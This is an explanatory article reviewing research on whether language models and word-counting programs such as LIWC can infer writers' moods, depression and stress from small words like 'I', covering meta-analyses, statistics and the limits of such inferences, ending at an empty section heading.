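# Language models inferring users' emotional states from subtle linguistic cues

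## What is a language model inferring, and which words does it read?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model can also estimate how a writer feels from a piece of their writing, even if they never mention a feeling. Psychologists made such estimates from word choice long before chatbots existed, and some of the cues they found were words that seem to mean very little, such as "I", "but" and "not".

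Suppose two people ask a chatbot for the same help. One writes, "Please cut this cover letter to one page. The deadline is Friday, and any of the three examples can go." The other writes, "I need my cover letter cut to one page by Friday, but I can't see what I should take out."

Both writers ask for the same thing, and neither names a feeling. Many readers would still guess that the second writer is under more strain, based on little more than "I need" in place of "please", a "can't", and many self-references. The guess might be right, or the second writer might simply not have decided what to cut, which is all that writer literally said.

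The second message could include one more sentence. "I'm really anxious about this job" states a feeling that the writer chose to disclose. "I was laid off in March and this is my fortieth application" names no feeling, but anyone who has looked for work can infer one from what the writer describes, using ordinary knowledge of how people react to events. Without either sentence, only style is left, and an inference from style is weaker because it applies a pattern that researchers found across many people to one person. Description and style can overlap, as when the writer's statement that they can't see what to cut describes a small difficulty and also contains a string of pronouns. The distinction still matters, because a model can be very good at recognizing stated feelings and close to useless at inferring feelings from style.

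### Function words and the program that counts them

Function words are short grammatical words: pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, negations and auxiliary verbs. Content words, such as "letter" or "funeral", carry the subject matter. About half the words in the second message are function words, which is normal for English. According to *The Psychological Functions of Function Words* (Chung and Pennebaker, 2007), English has fewer than 400 of them, while the average native speaker knows well over 100,000 words. Yet they make up more than half of daily speech, so almost any text contains many of them, whatever its topic.

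People also choose these words with very little attention. Chung and Pennebaker ask their readers whether the chapter contains more articles ("a", "an", "the") than normal speech does. It does, at 6.6% of words against 4.0%, but few readers would have been keeping track. This inattention is a large part of the appeal for psychologists, because someone who wants to seem fine can easily avoid the word "miserable" but is unlikely to monitor their pronouns.

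The modern practice of counting such words comes mainly from James Pennebaker, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin. In the 1980s he found that people who wrote about emotional upheavals were in better physical health afterwards, and he wanted to know which features of the essays went with the improvement. *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010) reports that human judges who rated the essays disagreed with one another even after training, that the work was slow and expensive, and that reading depressing stories tended to make the judges depressed. So Pennebaker and Martha Francis wrote a program to do the counting. The physician Walter Weintraub had earlier spent a decade counting words by hand in speeches and medical interviews, and had noticed that "I", "me" and "my" went with depression, but other researchers largely ignored the finding.

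The program is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC (pronounced "Luke"). It looks up each word of a text in a set of lists. Some lists are easy to draw up, such as the list of articles, since English has only three. For a list such as negative emotion words, panels of three judges voted on each candidate word, and a majority decided whether to include it. LIWC then reports the percentage of the text's words that fell in each list.

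One of those percentages is I-talk, the share of a person's words that are first-person singular pronouns (I, me, my, mine, myself). Four of the 20 words in the second cover-letter message are such pronouns ("I", "my", "I" and "I"), so its I-talk is 20%. The first message also has 20 words but none of these pronouns, so its I-talk is 0%.

That difference is much less dramatic than it looks. If the second writer had ended with "what should come out" instead of "what I should take out", the score would have been three words out of 19, or 16%, with no change in meaning. Genre also affects the score. In Chung and Pennebaker's archive of about 67 million words of text and speech, the word "I" alone made up 1.0% of published writing and 5.8% of essays about emotional events. In LIWC's *How It Works*, the program's makers call it a relatively crude instrument and advise some skepticism about any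 text of fewer than 25 to 50 words. Many messages to a chatbot are shorter than that.

Counting words also ignores context. LIWC files "mad" under anger, so "mad as a hatter" and "mad about him" both raise a writer's anger score. The defense of counting is that a happy writer will use enough happy words over a long text to outweigh the occasional mistake, but a single sentence has too few words for this to work.

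### What a language model does differently

A language model splits a text into words and parts of words, turns each piece into a long series of numbers, and then repeatedly adjusts those numbers based on the pieces that came before. The final numbers for "mad" in "my boss makes me mad" therefore differ from those for "mad" in "stark raving mad". In "mad as a hatter", the clue comes after "mad", so it affects the numbers for the later words instead. The model processes "I", "but", "Friday", punctuation and the order of clauses in the same way. It has no fixed list of words to look for, so no programmer has to decide that pronouns matter. If pronouns help predict what people write next, the model can learn that in training.

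A drawback of using a language model is that nobody can easily tell which words produced its answer. With LIWC, one can point to the four pronouns. If a language model judges the second writer to be stressed, the judgment might come from the pronouns, from "can't", from the deadline, or from an association between cover letters and unhappy people.

This makes it easy to misread good results. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, prompted language models to estimate the feelings of American service-industry workers from short texts, and their system ranked first in a research competition. But the workers had written the texts in answer to the question "How are you feeling?", and 48% of the training texts were bare lists of feeling words. The system therefore succeeded largely with stated feelings, which is little evidence of whether a model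 could tell the two cover-letter writers apart. To test that, a researcher would have to hold the content fixed and vary only the small words.

### Why feelings might show in small words

The best-developed explanation is self-focused attention, which *Me, myself, and I* (Brockmeyer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2015) describes as awareness of information about oneself that comes from within rather than through the senses. In the theories it reviews, a person who turns inward compares how things are with how they ought to be. The person works on closing the gap if that looks possible, but may otherwise get stuck repeating the comparison, in a cycle that reinforces the low mood. People talk about whatever has their attention, so self-focus shows up in their pronouns. Tausczik and Pennebaker cite a 1975 experiment in which people used "I" and "me" more when they sat in front of a mirror.

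Brockmeyer and colleagues tested whether I-talk tracks this kind of attention. Their participants wrote about one of the saddest and one of the happiest moments of their lives. Among 29 people who had never been depressed, those who used more first-person pronouns in the sad story also reported more brooding, meaning passive dwelling on the gap between where one is and where one wants to be. They did not report more reflection, meaning turning inward to solve a problem. This pattern fits the theory, but the link with brooding disappeared among the depressed patients, which is a problem for a measure meant mainly for use in depression.

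Lying should have the opposite effect on the same pronouns. In *Lying Words* (2003), Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues treat "I" as an implicit claim of ownership over a statement. Liars may drop it to distance themselves from the lie, or because they have no personal experience to report. Pennebaker said in UT Austin's *Word choice detects everything from love to lies to leadership* (2011) that liars "are psychologically distancing themselves."

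Newman and colleagues also propose an explanation based on mental load. Inventing a story and keeping it consistent takes effort, which leaves less capacity for fine distinctions. A truthful person can easily explain both what they did and what they didn't do, using words such as "but", "except" and "without". A liar finds it easier to string together simple actions, such as "I walked home". They developed this explanation for lying, so applying it to stress requires the further assumption that worry uses up the same capacity as invention. That assumption is plausible but needs its own evidence.

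These accounts conflict on the second cover-letter message. Its I-talk fits self-focused attention, but its "but" marks a distinction, and the load account predicts that people under strain make fewer distinctions. Chung and Pennebaker also report that people say "I" more when they are the lower-status party in a conversation, and that women and younger people say it more than men and older people. A high count could therefore reflect low mood, or the age and status of the writer, such as a 22-year-old writing politely to a professor.

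Researchers also disagree about whether the words people use affect their state of mind or only reflect it. Pennebaker's group tried several times, without success, to change how people felt or thought by making them use different pronouns, so Chung and Pennebaker conclude that function words only reflect a state of mind. Brockmeyer and colleagues, however, cite experiments that raised self-focus by having people write essays full of "I". The disagreement matters less to someone who only wants to infer a feeling, since either direction would produce a correlation.

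### Which feeling, and according to whom

If the second writer is low, they may have felt that way only this afternoon or most days since spring. Psychologists call how someone feels now a state, and how they tend to feel over months or years a trait. Researchers can study both with the same data. For *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022) asked 60 Dutch speakers to rate their feelings on a phone ten times a day for two weeks, while an app collected what they typed and said. The researchers studied states by comparing each moment with that person's own average, and traits by comparing those averages between people.

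A single message from a stranger doesn't properly allow either comparison, because it comes with no personal average. That is a real handicap. A pilot study of depressed patients, *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity*, found that differences between patients accounted for only 14% to 32% of the variation in the word categories it examined, including first-person pronouns. The rest was variation within the same person from one sample to the next, which will reflect both mood and topic.

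Feelings also differ in kind, and many researchers place them on two scales, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which some authors call activation, is how activated or calm the person is. Panic and gloom are both unpleasant, but panic is higher in arousal. Contentment is pleasant and calm. "Strain" and "low mood" can be equally unpleasant but differ widely in arousal, which is harder to infer from text than valence is. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) note in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* that arousal comes through more in the voice.

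The correct label for a text can come from the writer, who reports what they felt (self-reported emotion), or from a reader, who judges the emotion from the text (perceived emotion). Most datasets contain only the reader's judgment because it is much cheaper to collect, and it is easy to mistake that judgment for a slightly noisy version of the writer's own report.

People's reports of their own feelings can differ widely from outside raters' judgments. El-Tawil and colleagues studied recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, outside raters agreed with the speakers at about 0.30 for valence and about zero for arousal. Agreement was far higher in a second dataset, of acted conversations, at 0.78 and 0.56, but those speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, much like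 outside observers. In customer-service chats, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found agreement of about 0.21 between participants and annotators, on a measure where 0 means no better than chance. The annotators often missed fear and relief that participants reported.

Language models also have trouble telling what a writer feels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people labeled the emotions in their own social media posts, and strangers and five language models then labeled the same posts. The models did somewhat better than the strangers, but both matched the writers' labels poorly. Even these results may overstate how well either can tell what a writer felt, because the writers labeled the emotions they believed the post expressed, up to a year after writing it, and a person can post something cheerful on a terrible day. A model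 could therefore predict very well how other people will read a message and still be wrong about the person who wrote it.

### Four statistics, with an umbrella

Researchers report their results in a few numbers. As an analogy, someone might look at the sky every morning to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Correlation, written r, is the strength of a linear association between two measurements. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear association. Darker morning skies tend to be followed by more rain, so darkness and rainfall are positively correlated. An r of 0.10 means that one measurement accounts for only 1% of the variance in the other.

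AUC (short for "area under the curve") measures how well a score separates two groups. For a depression score, it is the chance that a randomly chosen person with depression scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means that every person with depression scores higher than every person without it.

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition, which here is the share of days with rain. The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct, or how often it rains on days with an umbrella.

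Suppose it rains on 10 days out of 100, and the sky looks dark on 8 of those days and on 18 of the 90 dry ones. Someone who predicts rain whenever the sky looks dark will be right on 8 of 26 days, a positive predictive value of 31%. In a town where it rains on 50 days out of 100, the same rule with the same error rates will be right 40 times and wrong 10 times, a positive predictive value of 80%.

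## How closely do pronouns and other function words track low mood and depression?

People with more symptoms of depression say "I" slightly more often than other people do. This link is well established, and researchers have found it in essays, interviews and social media posts. It is less clear where the link disappears and how specific it is to depression.

*A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations between depression and the use of words like "I" and "me", covering 3,758 people. The average correlation, which gave more weight to more precise studies, was r = 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 0.10 to 0.16. Such averages can be too high because researchers who find no effect often don't publish. Edwards and Holtzman therefore included many unpublished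 correlations, and they found no reliable difference between those and the published ones. The correlation also didn't differ reliably by gender.

Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, pooled data on 4,754 people from six labs in the United States and Germany. They preregistered their analysis plan, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report the most flattering one. The correlation was 0.10, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.13. Edwards and Holtzman were also co-authors, so the study isn't a fully independent check on their earlier figure.

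*Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress* (Blue, 2018) reports rough estimates from the psychologist Matthias Mehl, another co-author. The average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, of which about 1,400 are first-person singular pronouns. People prone to distress may say up to 2,000. These pronouns therefore make up about 9% of words on average and 12.5% at the high end, but the typical gap must be much smaller because the correlation is 0.10.

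### Where the link appears and where it vanishes

Tackman and colleagues had enough text to analyze each kind of pronoun separately. Use of "I" and "me" was associated with depression, but use of "my" was not. Tackman and Mehl suggested to Blue that "my" draws attention away from the self because it connects the speaker to someone or something else, as in "my sister".

They also sorted the texts by setting. The link appeared when people talked or wrote about personal matters such as a breakup, about their identity, or about whatever was passing through their minds. It did not appear in impersonal tasks, such as describing a picture. A natural explanation is self-focused attention. Even someone who is brooding has few occasions to say "I" while describing a photograph of a harbor, because they are not the subject.

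Tackman and colleagues found no link between pronoun use and depression in impersonal text. This is a serious problem for inferring moods from requests to a chatbot, since many of those requests are impersonal. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula says nothing about their life, so a model has only their style to go on. Pronouns may be more informative when a user writes about a breakup, but the breakup itself is much better evidence of how they feel.

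The medium seems to matter less than the topic. According to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, Edwards and Holtzman concluded that the link is equally present in speech and writing, and in private and public language. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* reports that users of krisenchat, a German chat counseling service for children and adolescents, were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms if their I-talk was higher. Those users had come to discuss their own troubles, though, so this was a personal setting too.

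Even in personal writing, the link between I-talk and depressive symptoms depends on whether the story is sad or happy. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, randomly assigned 457 students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience. I-talk correlated with depressive symptoms at r = 0.15 among students who wrote about a sad memory and at r = -0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among those who wrote about a happy one. The difference between the two correlations was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.037).

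*Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder* (Himmelstein, Barb and colleagues, 2018) found a stronger version of this pattern in people with diagnosed depression. Depressed people used "I" more when they described negative memories, while healthy people used it more when they described positive ones. The groups did not differ on neutral memories, or in their overall use of "I", "me" and "mine". Frequent use of "I" in an account of a happy event, such as a wedding, may therefore reflect enjoyment of the memory.

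### Depression or distress in general

Depressed people also tend to be anxious, tense and easily upset. Psychologists call a lasting tendency towards such feelings negative emotionality, or neuroticism, and Tackman and colleagues tested whether it could explain the link between depression and saying "I" more. When they compared, in effect, people with similar levels of negative emotionality, the link shrank substantially. When they instead compared people with similar levels of depression, those with more negative emotionality still said "I" more, and this second link did not shrink much.

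So I-talk mostly reflects a proneness to distress, a trait that depressed people tend to share with anxious people and worriers. Frequent I-talk is weak evidence that someone is depressed, and even weaker evidence that they are depressed rather than, say, anxious.

Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues found much the same ordering in *Notes from the Underground*, which combined results on several traits. I-talk correlated at 0.15 with neuroticism and 0.14 with rumination (repetitive dwelling on one's troubles), but only 0.10 with depression. Rumination also statistically accounted for part of the link between neuroticism and I-talk. This fits Brockmeyer and colleagues' finding that never-depressed participants' pronoun use in sad stories was associated with brooding.

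Saying "I" often is not a sign of narcissism in general, though many people would guess that it is. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey, Brucks and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of 0.02 between narcissism and I-talk, and nothing larger in any of the settings sampled. Holtzman and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.12 with vulnerable narcissism, the insecure and easily wounded kind, but attributed it to overlap with neuroticism. A language model could pick up the stereotype as easily as the real pattern, because it learns from what people write, including their mistaken beliefs about one another.

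### Pronouns compared with emotion words

In *Linguistic features in depression*, Tølbøll (2019) ran separate meta-analyses for first-person singular pronouns such as "I", negative emotion words such as "sad" and "hopeless", and positive emotion words. Some studies compared depressed people with healthy controls. For these, Tølbøll used Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Other studies correlated word use with symptom severity.

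| Words counted | Depressed people against controls, d (95% interval) | Correlation with severity, r (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First-person singular pronouns | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.27) |
| Negative emotion words | 0.72 (0.32 to 1.13) | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) |
| Positive emotion words | -0.38 (-0.72 to -0.05) | -0.21 (-0.34 to -0.08) |

On these figures, neither kind of word clearly predicts better. Negative emotion words best separate depressed people from controls, but that result comes from only six studies, and the smaller ones tended to report larger effects, which suggests that weaker results may have gone unpublished. Pronouns track severity about as well as positive emotion words do, and possibly better than negative ones. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.44 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62 and a d of 0.72 to about 0.69,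 both modest improvements on the 0.5 expected by chance.

Blue reports that in Tackman and colleagues' much larger dataset, negative emotionality was also not much more closely related to negative emotion words than to I-talk. That is a respectable result for a pronoun, since emotion words often state the feeling outright. But Tølbøll analyzed each kind of word separately, so the table doesn't show how much pronouns would add once the emotion words had been counted.

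Tølbøll's correlation of 0.19 for pronouns is nearly double Tackman and colleagues' 0.10, but I trust the lower figure more. Tølbøll's paper appeared in a student journal, and its discussion section gives the same correlation as 0.23. More importantly, participants in almost all the studies Tølbøll averaged were asked about their own lives. They kept diaries, or wrote about a serious loss or their deepest thoughts about sex. The link is strongest in those settings, and the average includes no tasks like the picture descriptions that lowered Tackman and colleagues' figure.

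### "Always", "never" and the other small words

Absolutist words, such as "always", "never" and "nothing", leave no room for degree. Therapists have long associated all-or-nothing thinking with depression, so these words are an obvious place to look for it. *Text-Based Detection of the Risk of Depression* cites an earlier case study by Demjén, who found such extremes in the diaries and other works of Sylvia Plath, the American writer who lived with depression and killed herself at 30. Because the study covers only one writer, it is limited evidence of a general link.

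In 2018, Mohammed Al-Mosaiwi and Tom Johnstone tested the idea on a larger scale by comparing internet forums. They found more absolutist words in forums about anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts than in control forums. PsyPost's *People with depression use language differently*, an article from the research team, presents these words as a way to help predict accurately whether someone has depression.

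A comparison of forums can't support that claim. Posting in a depression forum is different from having a diagnosis or a questionnaire score. People also go there to write about the worst parts of their lives, so it is hard to tell whether their word choices reflect depression or the topic. Nor does the comparison show whether the same person would use more of these words when asking for help with a tax form. Also, only some absolutist words are function words. "Never" is one, but an adverb such as "completely" carries more meaning of its own.

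There is little evidence that other function words track depression. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, which covers 21 earlier reviews of mood disorders, calls greater use of first-person language the most consistent finding about word choice in depression. It cites only one review that found more third-person pronouns and one that found more auxiliary verbs. Results for "we" conflict. Depressed people often withdraw from others, so they might be expected to use the word less. Less depressed Facebook users did write "we" more often in a study of Black and White Americans discussed below, but "we" did not predict psychiatric symptoms among krisenchat's users. Tuck and colleagues found no reliable link between depressive symptoms and a broader list of words about togetherness, which included "we".

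### Following the same people over time

Pronouns might be more useful for predicting later depression than for detecting current depression. In *First-person Pronoun Use in Spoken Language as a Predictor of Future Depressive Symptoms*, Zimmermann, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2017) recorded the natural speech of 29 hospital patients with depression. The patients' use of first-person singular pronouns had no significant link with how depressed they were at the time, but it did predict how depressed they were about eight months later, even after the researchers controlled for their symptoms at the start of the study or at discharge.

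If that result holds up, it would be more valuable than anything in the meta-analyses, because it concerns something the clinicians didn't already know. But in a sample of only 29 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the lack of a significant link at the start is almost no evidence against one, and a surprising positive result could easily be due to chance. The prediction came mainly from "me" and "my", whereas Tackman and colleagues, with more than 150 times as many people, found no link between depression and "my". Zimmermann and colleagues described their own evidence as preliminary.

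Because momentary mood is a state, evidence that I-talk tracks it would have to show that a person's I-talk rises above their own usual level when they feel low. A correlation across people doesn't guarantee this, because someone could say "I" more than other people do overall but no more on bad days than on good ones.

The pilot study *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity* tested this in 30 patients at a hospital in Mannheim, Germany. Their treatment included staying awake for 36 hours, which can lift depression quickly, so the researchers could expect large changes in mood within days. Two or three times a day, the patients rated their feelings on a phone and recorded a 10- to 20-second video describing how they felt. This produced 744 usable pairs of ratings and videos, with about 38 words in each video.

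When a patient's I-talk was above their own average, their depression rating was barely higher. The standardized coefficient, which can be read much like a correlation here, was 0.08 and not statistically significant. It was 0.07 for negative feelings in general, which just met the study's strict threshold, and no larger than 0.05 in either direction for how pleasant, energetic or calm the patients felt. Emotion words tracked the ratings more closely. The coefficients for depression were 0.16 for negative words and -0.14 for positive ones, and for pleasantness they were -0.28 and 0.22. Use of the past tense tracked none of the ratings, although some theories of depression suggest it would.

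The researchers in that study had asked the patients to say how they felt, which gave emotion words an unfair advantage. That advantage disappears in ordinary conversation. In *The Language of Well-Being* (Sun, Kern and colleagues, 2020), 185 students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and rated their emotions four times a day. The researchers matched 1,579 ratings with what the student had said in the surrounding three hours, about 177 words on average. LIWC's counts of positive and negative emotion words had no significant association with the students' ratings of their emotions.

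Sun and colleagues also describe a 2018 study by Ethan Kross and others, who followed 311 Facebook users and found that LIWC's emotion scores for their posts did not track their moods either. Human judges who read the same posts could partly tell how the writers felt, so the posts contained information about mood that the word counts did not capture. Some of it was presumably in the events people described, such as a canceled trip or a night out with friends, which can suggest a mood without any emotion words. Language models also process whole sentences, so they may be able to use this information too, but the study is not evidence that they can infer moods from function words.

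Emotion words follow mood when people describe their inner lives. In *The words of our inner worlds* (2026), participants described episodes of mind-wandering and dreams, and their emotion words matched their own ratings of how each episode felt, both between people and within the same person. Even though the Mannheim patients had a similar task, their pronoun use changed very little with their moods.

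The experiment by Tuck and colleagues hints at a larger effect. Students who wrote about a sad memory averaged 10.5% I-talk, against 8.3% for those who wrote about a happy one. This gap of nearly 0.6 standard deviations is larger than Tølbøll's gap of 0.44 between depressed people and controls. But the students also listened to sad or happy music while they wrote, and their moods shifted as intended, so the extra pronouns could have come from their mood or from the kind of story they told. Either explanation is a problem for someone trying to infer a stranger's mood. If the story caused the difference, a three-minute writing prompt can change I-talk by more than depression does.

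### Black and White Americans, and other languages

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024) gave good reason to doubt that the link between "I" and depression is roughly universal, as most researchers had assumed until recently. Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, and matched the groups on age and gender. Participants filled in a standard depression questionnaire and shared their status updates.

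Across the whole sample, more depressed people had higher I-talk, as in earlier work. But when Rai and colleagues analyzed Black and White participants separately, the pattern held only for White participants. Among Black participants, I-talk stayed about the same however depressed they were. I-talk varied about as much among Black participants as among White participants, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the missing correlation.

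Some content words showed the same split. Rai and colleagues used a program to group words that tend to occur together. Of the resulting clusters, 23 expressed negative emotion and correlated with depression in the sample as a whole. Five of these, including clusters about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, correlated with depression only among White participants. A model trained on Black participants' posts still predicted depression poorly in other Black participants. Its predictions correlated with their depression scores at only 0.13, compared with 0.39 for a model trained and tested on White participants.

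Nobody knows why, but Rai and colleagues suggest that Black and White Americans may differ in how they see themselves in relation to others, that depression may not show in Black Americans' language, or that it may show in features they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. The study covers one platform and two groups, so the pattern may not carry over to private messages.

Black participants used "I" more overall, whether or not they were depressed. A system that flagged everyone who used "I" above a fixed rate would flag Black users more often, and the flag wouldn't help identify which of them were depressed. The averages from earlier research can't rule this out, because a mostly White sample can produce a reliable correlation of 0.10 even if the link is absent in everyone else.

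Grammar partly explains the differences between languages. English speakers usually have to include the subject of a sentence, so they keep saying "I" when they talk about themselves. Korean speakers can leave the pronoun out when the subject is clear. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, a study of Korean patients with bipolar disorder, found no significant association between I-talk and the severity of their depression, and names dropped pronouns as one possible reason. The other possible reason is that everyone in the sample already had a mood disorder, which would make any link harder to see.

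Chinese writers often drop the subject too. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that first-person singular pronouns played no important part in a model for recognizing depressed users of Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers note that depressed users' comments often lacked subjects, and that Chinese speakers sometimes use the first-person pronoun to express closeness to the listener rather than to refer to themselves. In such a language, people could be absorbed in their own troubles yet use few first-person pronouns.

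## Do function words show that someone is under stress?

People under stress often say "I" more, as depressed people do, but researchers have found no pattern of function words that occurs only with stress. One difficulty is that "stress" can mean a stressful event, such as a divorce or a deadline, the feeling of being overwhelmed, or the body's response, such as changes in hormones or immune cells. These don't always occur together. For example, both writers in the cover-letter example have the same Friday deadline, but either may feel fine about it.

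### Stressful events

An event has a date, so researchers can compare what the same people wrote before and after it. The earlier writing gives them a personal baseline, which they don't have when they see only a single message.

For *Linguistic Markers of Psychological Change Surrounding September 11, 2001*, Cohn, Mehl and Pennebaker (2004) downloaded the online diaries of 1,084 Americans for the two months before and after the attacks. At first the diarists expressed more negative emotion, referred more to other people, and wrote with more "psychological distance". Pennebaker's group scores distance mainly from style, with articles and long words raising the score and "I" and present-tense verbs lowering it. After two weeks, the diarists' expressed mood had returned to normal, but their distance score stayed high for the next six weeks. Diarists who hardly mentioned the attacks showed comparable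 changes, so the topic alone can't explain them. These results are a problem for inferring feelings from style, because the diarists' style stayed unusual for weeks after their expressed mood had recovered.

Breakups have nearly the opposite effect on style. In *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation*, Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn (2021) analyzed over a million posts by 6,803 people who had posted in a Reddit forum about breakups. The posts dated from up to a year before the breakup to a year after it, and included some in forums about unrelated subjects such as sports and cooking. Starting up to three months before the breakup, people used "I" more and articles less, and most people's language returned to normal about six months after it. The signs appeared whether the person was leaving or being left, according to UT Austin's *Use of pronouns may show signs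 of an impeding breakup* (2021), which also reports a rise in "we".

Seraj and colleagues also found a drop in analytic thinking, but this is not a separate sign, because LIWC calculates its analytic score from function words. The score rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and negations, so a writer who says "I" more will tend to score as less analytic, however they reason. *Linguistic Analysis of Online Domestic Violence Testimonies in the Context of COVID-19*, another study of Reddit posts, found a correlation of -0.61 between the analytic score and I-talk.

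The breakup pattern seems to hold for other personal crises. The study's abstract, reprinted in the tutorial *LIWC*, reports similar changes among 5,144 people going through a divorce and 51,357 people facing other upheavals. The changes were weaker when the upheaval didn't involve a relationship, according to Technology Networks' *Changes in pronoun usage may predict impending breakups*.

I am less convinced by Seraj and colleagues' suggestion that the words could warn someone of a breakup they don't yet expect. The posts don't show when a person first had doubts, and the last three months of a failing relationship are often stressful in themselves. With a million posts, researchers can also detect an average change far too small to notice in one person's writing. And everyone in the sample had written about their breakup in public, which may be unusual. In *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression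 From Social Media Affect*, a study of Weibo users, only about 10% of the 77 people who reported a stressful life event had mentioned it in a post.

Whether people under stress use "I" more or less often may depend on the kind of event. *Increase of Collectivistic Expression in China During the COVID-19 Outbreak* compared social media posts from before and after the outbreak began. First-person singular pronouns became about 13% less frequent, while first-person plural pronouns such as "we" became about 52% more frequent. Perhaps people think more about the group when a threat is shared, as the September 11 diaries also suggest, and more about themselves after a private loss. The change in China could also come from the topic, since people discussing an epidemic have more reason to write "we".

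Experiments can separate the effect of an event from people's usual habits. *Does It Matter What I Say?* compared people who were being excluded, the people excluding them, and a control group. The excluded people said "I" more than the control group and "we" less, and the people excluding them said "I" less. Their use of articles did not differ reliably from the control group's. Exclusion is stressful, but the experiment can't show that stress was responsible, because exclusion also hurts and lowers a person's standing, and people of lower status tend to say "I" more anyway.

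### The feeling of being stressed

The most informative study of felt stress is Guntuku, Buffone and colleagues' *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress Using Social Media* (2018). The researchers asked 601 American social media users questions such as how often in the past month they had felt nervous and "stressed" or unable to control the important things in their lives. They compared the answers with the users' Facebook posts, controlling for age and gender.

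Of LIWC's 73 categories, I-talk had the strongest correlation with felt stress, at 0.22. Stressed users also used more adverbs such as "very" and "really" (0.17), which LIWC counts as function words, and more negations such as "not" and "never" (0.16). They used "we" less (-0.18). The second cover-letter message fits this pattern because it has four self-references and a "can't".

An r of 0.22 is about double the correlation Tackman and colleagues found for depression, though it accounts for only 5% of the variance. It may also be too high, since the strongest of 73 correlations in one sample will usually shrink in the next. Nobody appears to have combined studies of felt stress in a meta-analysis, as Edwards and Holtzman did for depression, so there is no better estimate.

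Guntuku and colleagues also used all the LIWC categories together, including those for content words, to predict the stress of users whose data the model had not seen. Even with more than 900 words from each user on each platform, the predictions correlated with reported stress at 0.29 for Facebook posts and 0.22 for tweets, compared with 0.25 for a model that used only age, gender and race. The stress questions covered a whole month, so the results also provide little evidence about who was stressed on a given afternoon.

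Stress may be harder to infer than depression or anxiety, even from content words. In *Linguistic markers of emotional reactivity* (2026), Ta-Johnson, Swafford and colleagues asked 106 emergency call takers and dispatchers to describe a stressful event at work and fill in a questionnaire that scores depression, anxiety and stress separately. People who used more unpleasant words had higher depression and anxiety scores, but neither the pleasantness nor the arousal of their words predicted stress scores. The sample was too small to rule out a weak link, and the researchers did not test function words.

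### Stress as readers perceive it

Training a model to detect stress takes many labeled texts, and the labels usually come from readers, as they do for other feelings. For *Dreaddit*, Turcan and McKeown (2019) collected 187,444 posts from ten Reddit forums on subjects such as abuse, anxiety and homelessness. They paid crowd workers to label five-sentence passages, with at least five workers judging each one, and kept 3,553 labeled passages. The workers judged whether the writer was expressing stress and a negative attitude about it, not whether the situation seemed stressful. The labels therefore record readers' impressions, and nobody asked the writers how they felt.

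The readers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they were unanimous on only 39% of the passages. One writer was facing eviction and had a dog in the hospital with diabetes and a bill they couldn't pay, but only three of five readers labeled the passage as stressed. Readers had been asked to judge what the writer expressed, and this writer mainly described the circumstances, though most people would be stressed by them.

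First-person singular pronouns made up 9.81% of the words in passages labeled "stress" and 6.53% in the others. This difference is weaker evidence that I-talk is a sign of stress than it looks, because the readers who chose the labels had seen the pronouns. Someone describing their own troubles will say "I" often and will also strike a reader as stressed, whatever they feel. Negative emotion words differed even more in relative terms, at 3.54% against 1.75%, so the readers could also judge stress from the content.

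Readers' impressions can be a poor guide to what writers report. Guntuku and colleagues tested TensiStrength, an existing program based on human ratings of tweets. Its scores correlated with users' own reports of stress at only 0.17 on Facebook and 0.11 on Twitter. Researchers still use reader-labeled data to train and test language models. *FedMentalCare* (2025), for instance, fine-tunes models on Dreaddit and recommends the dataset for uncovering implicit signs of stress. Crowd workers labeled Dreaddit, so a high score on it shows that a model matches their judgments, which may differ from what the writers would report.

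Neither dataset gives much support to extending the mental-load explanation from lying to stress. If it did apply, stressed people would make fewer distinctions and write simpler sentences. But Guntuku and colleagues' stressed users wrote more negations, and the "stress" passages in Dreaddit had slightly more conjunctions and more clauses per sentence, although those differences weren't statistically significant.

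### The body's response

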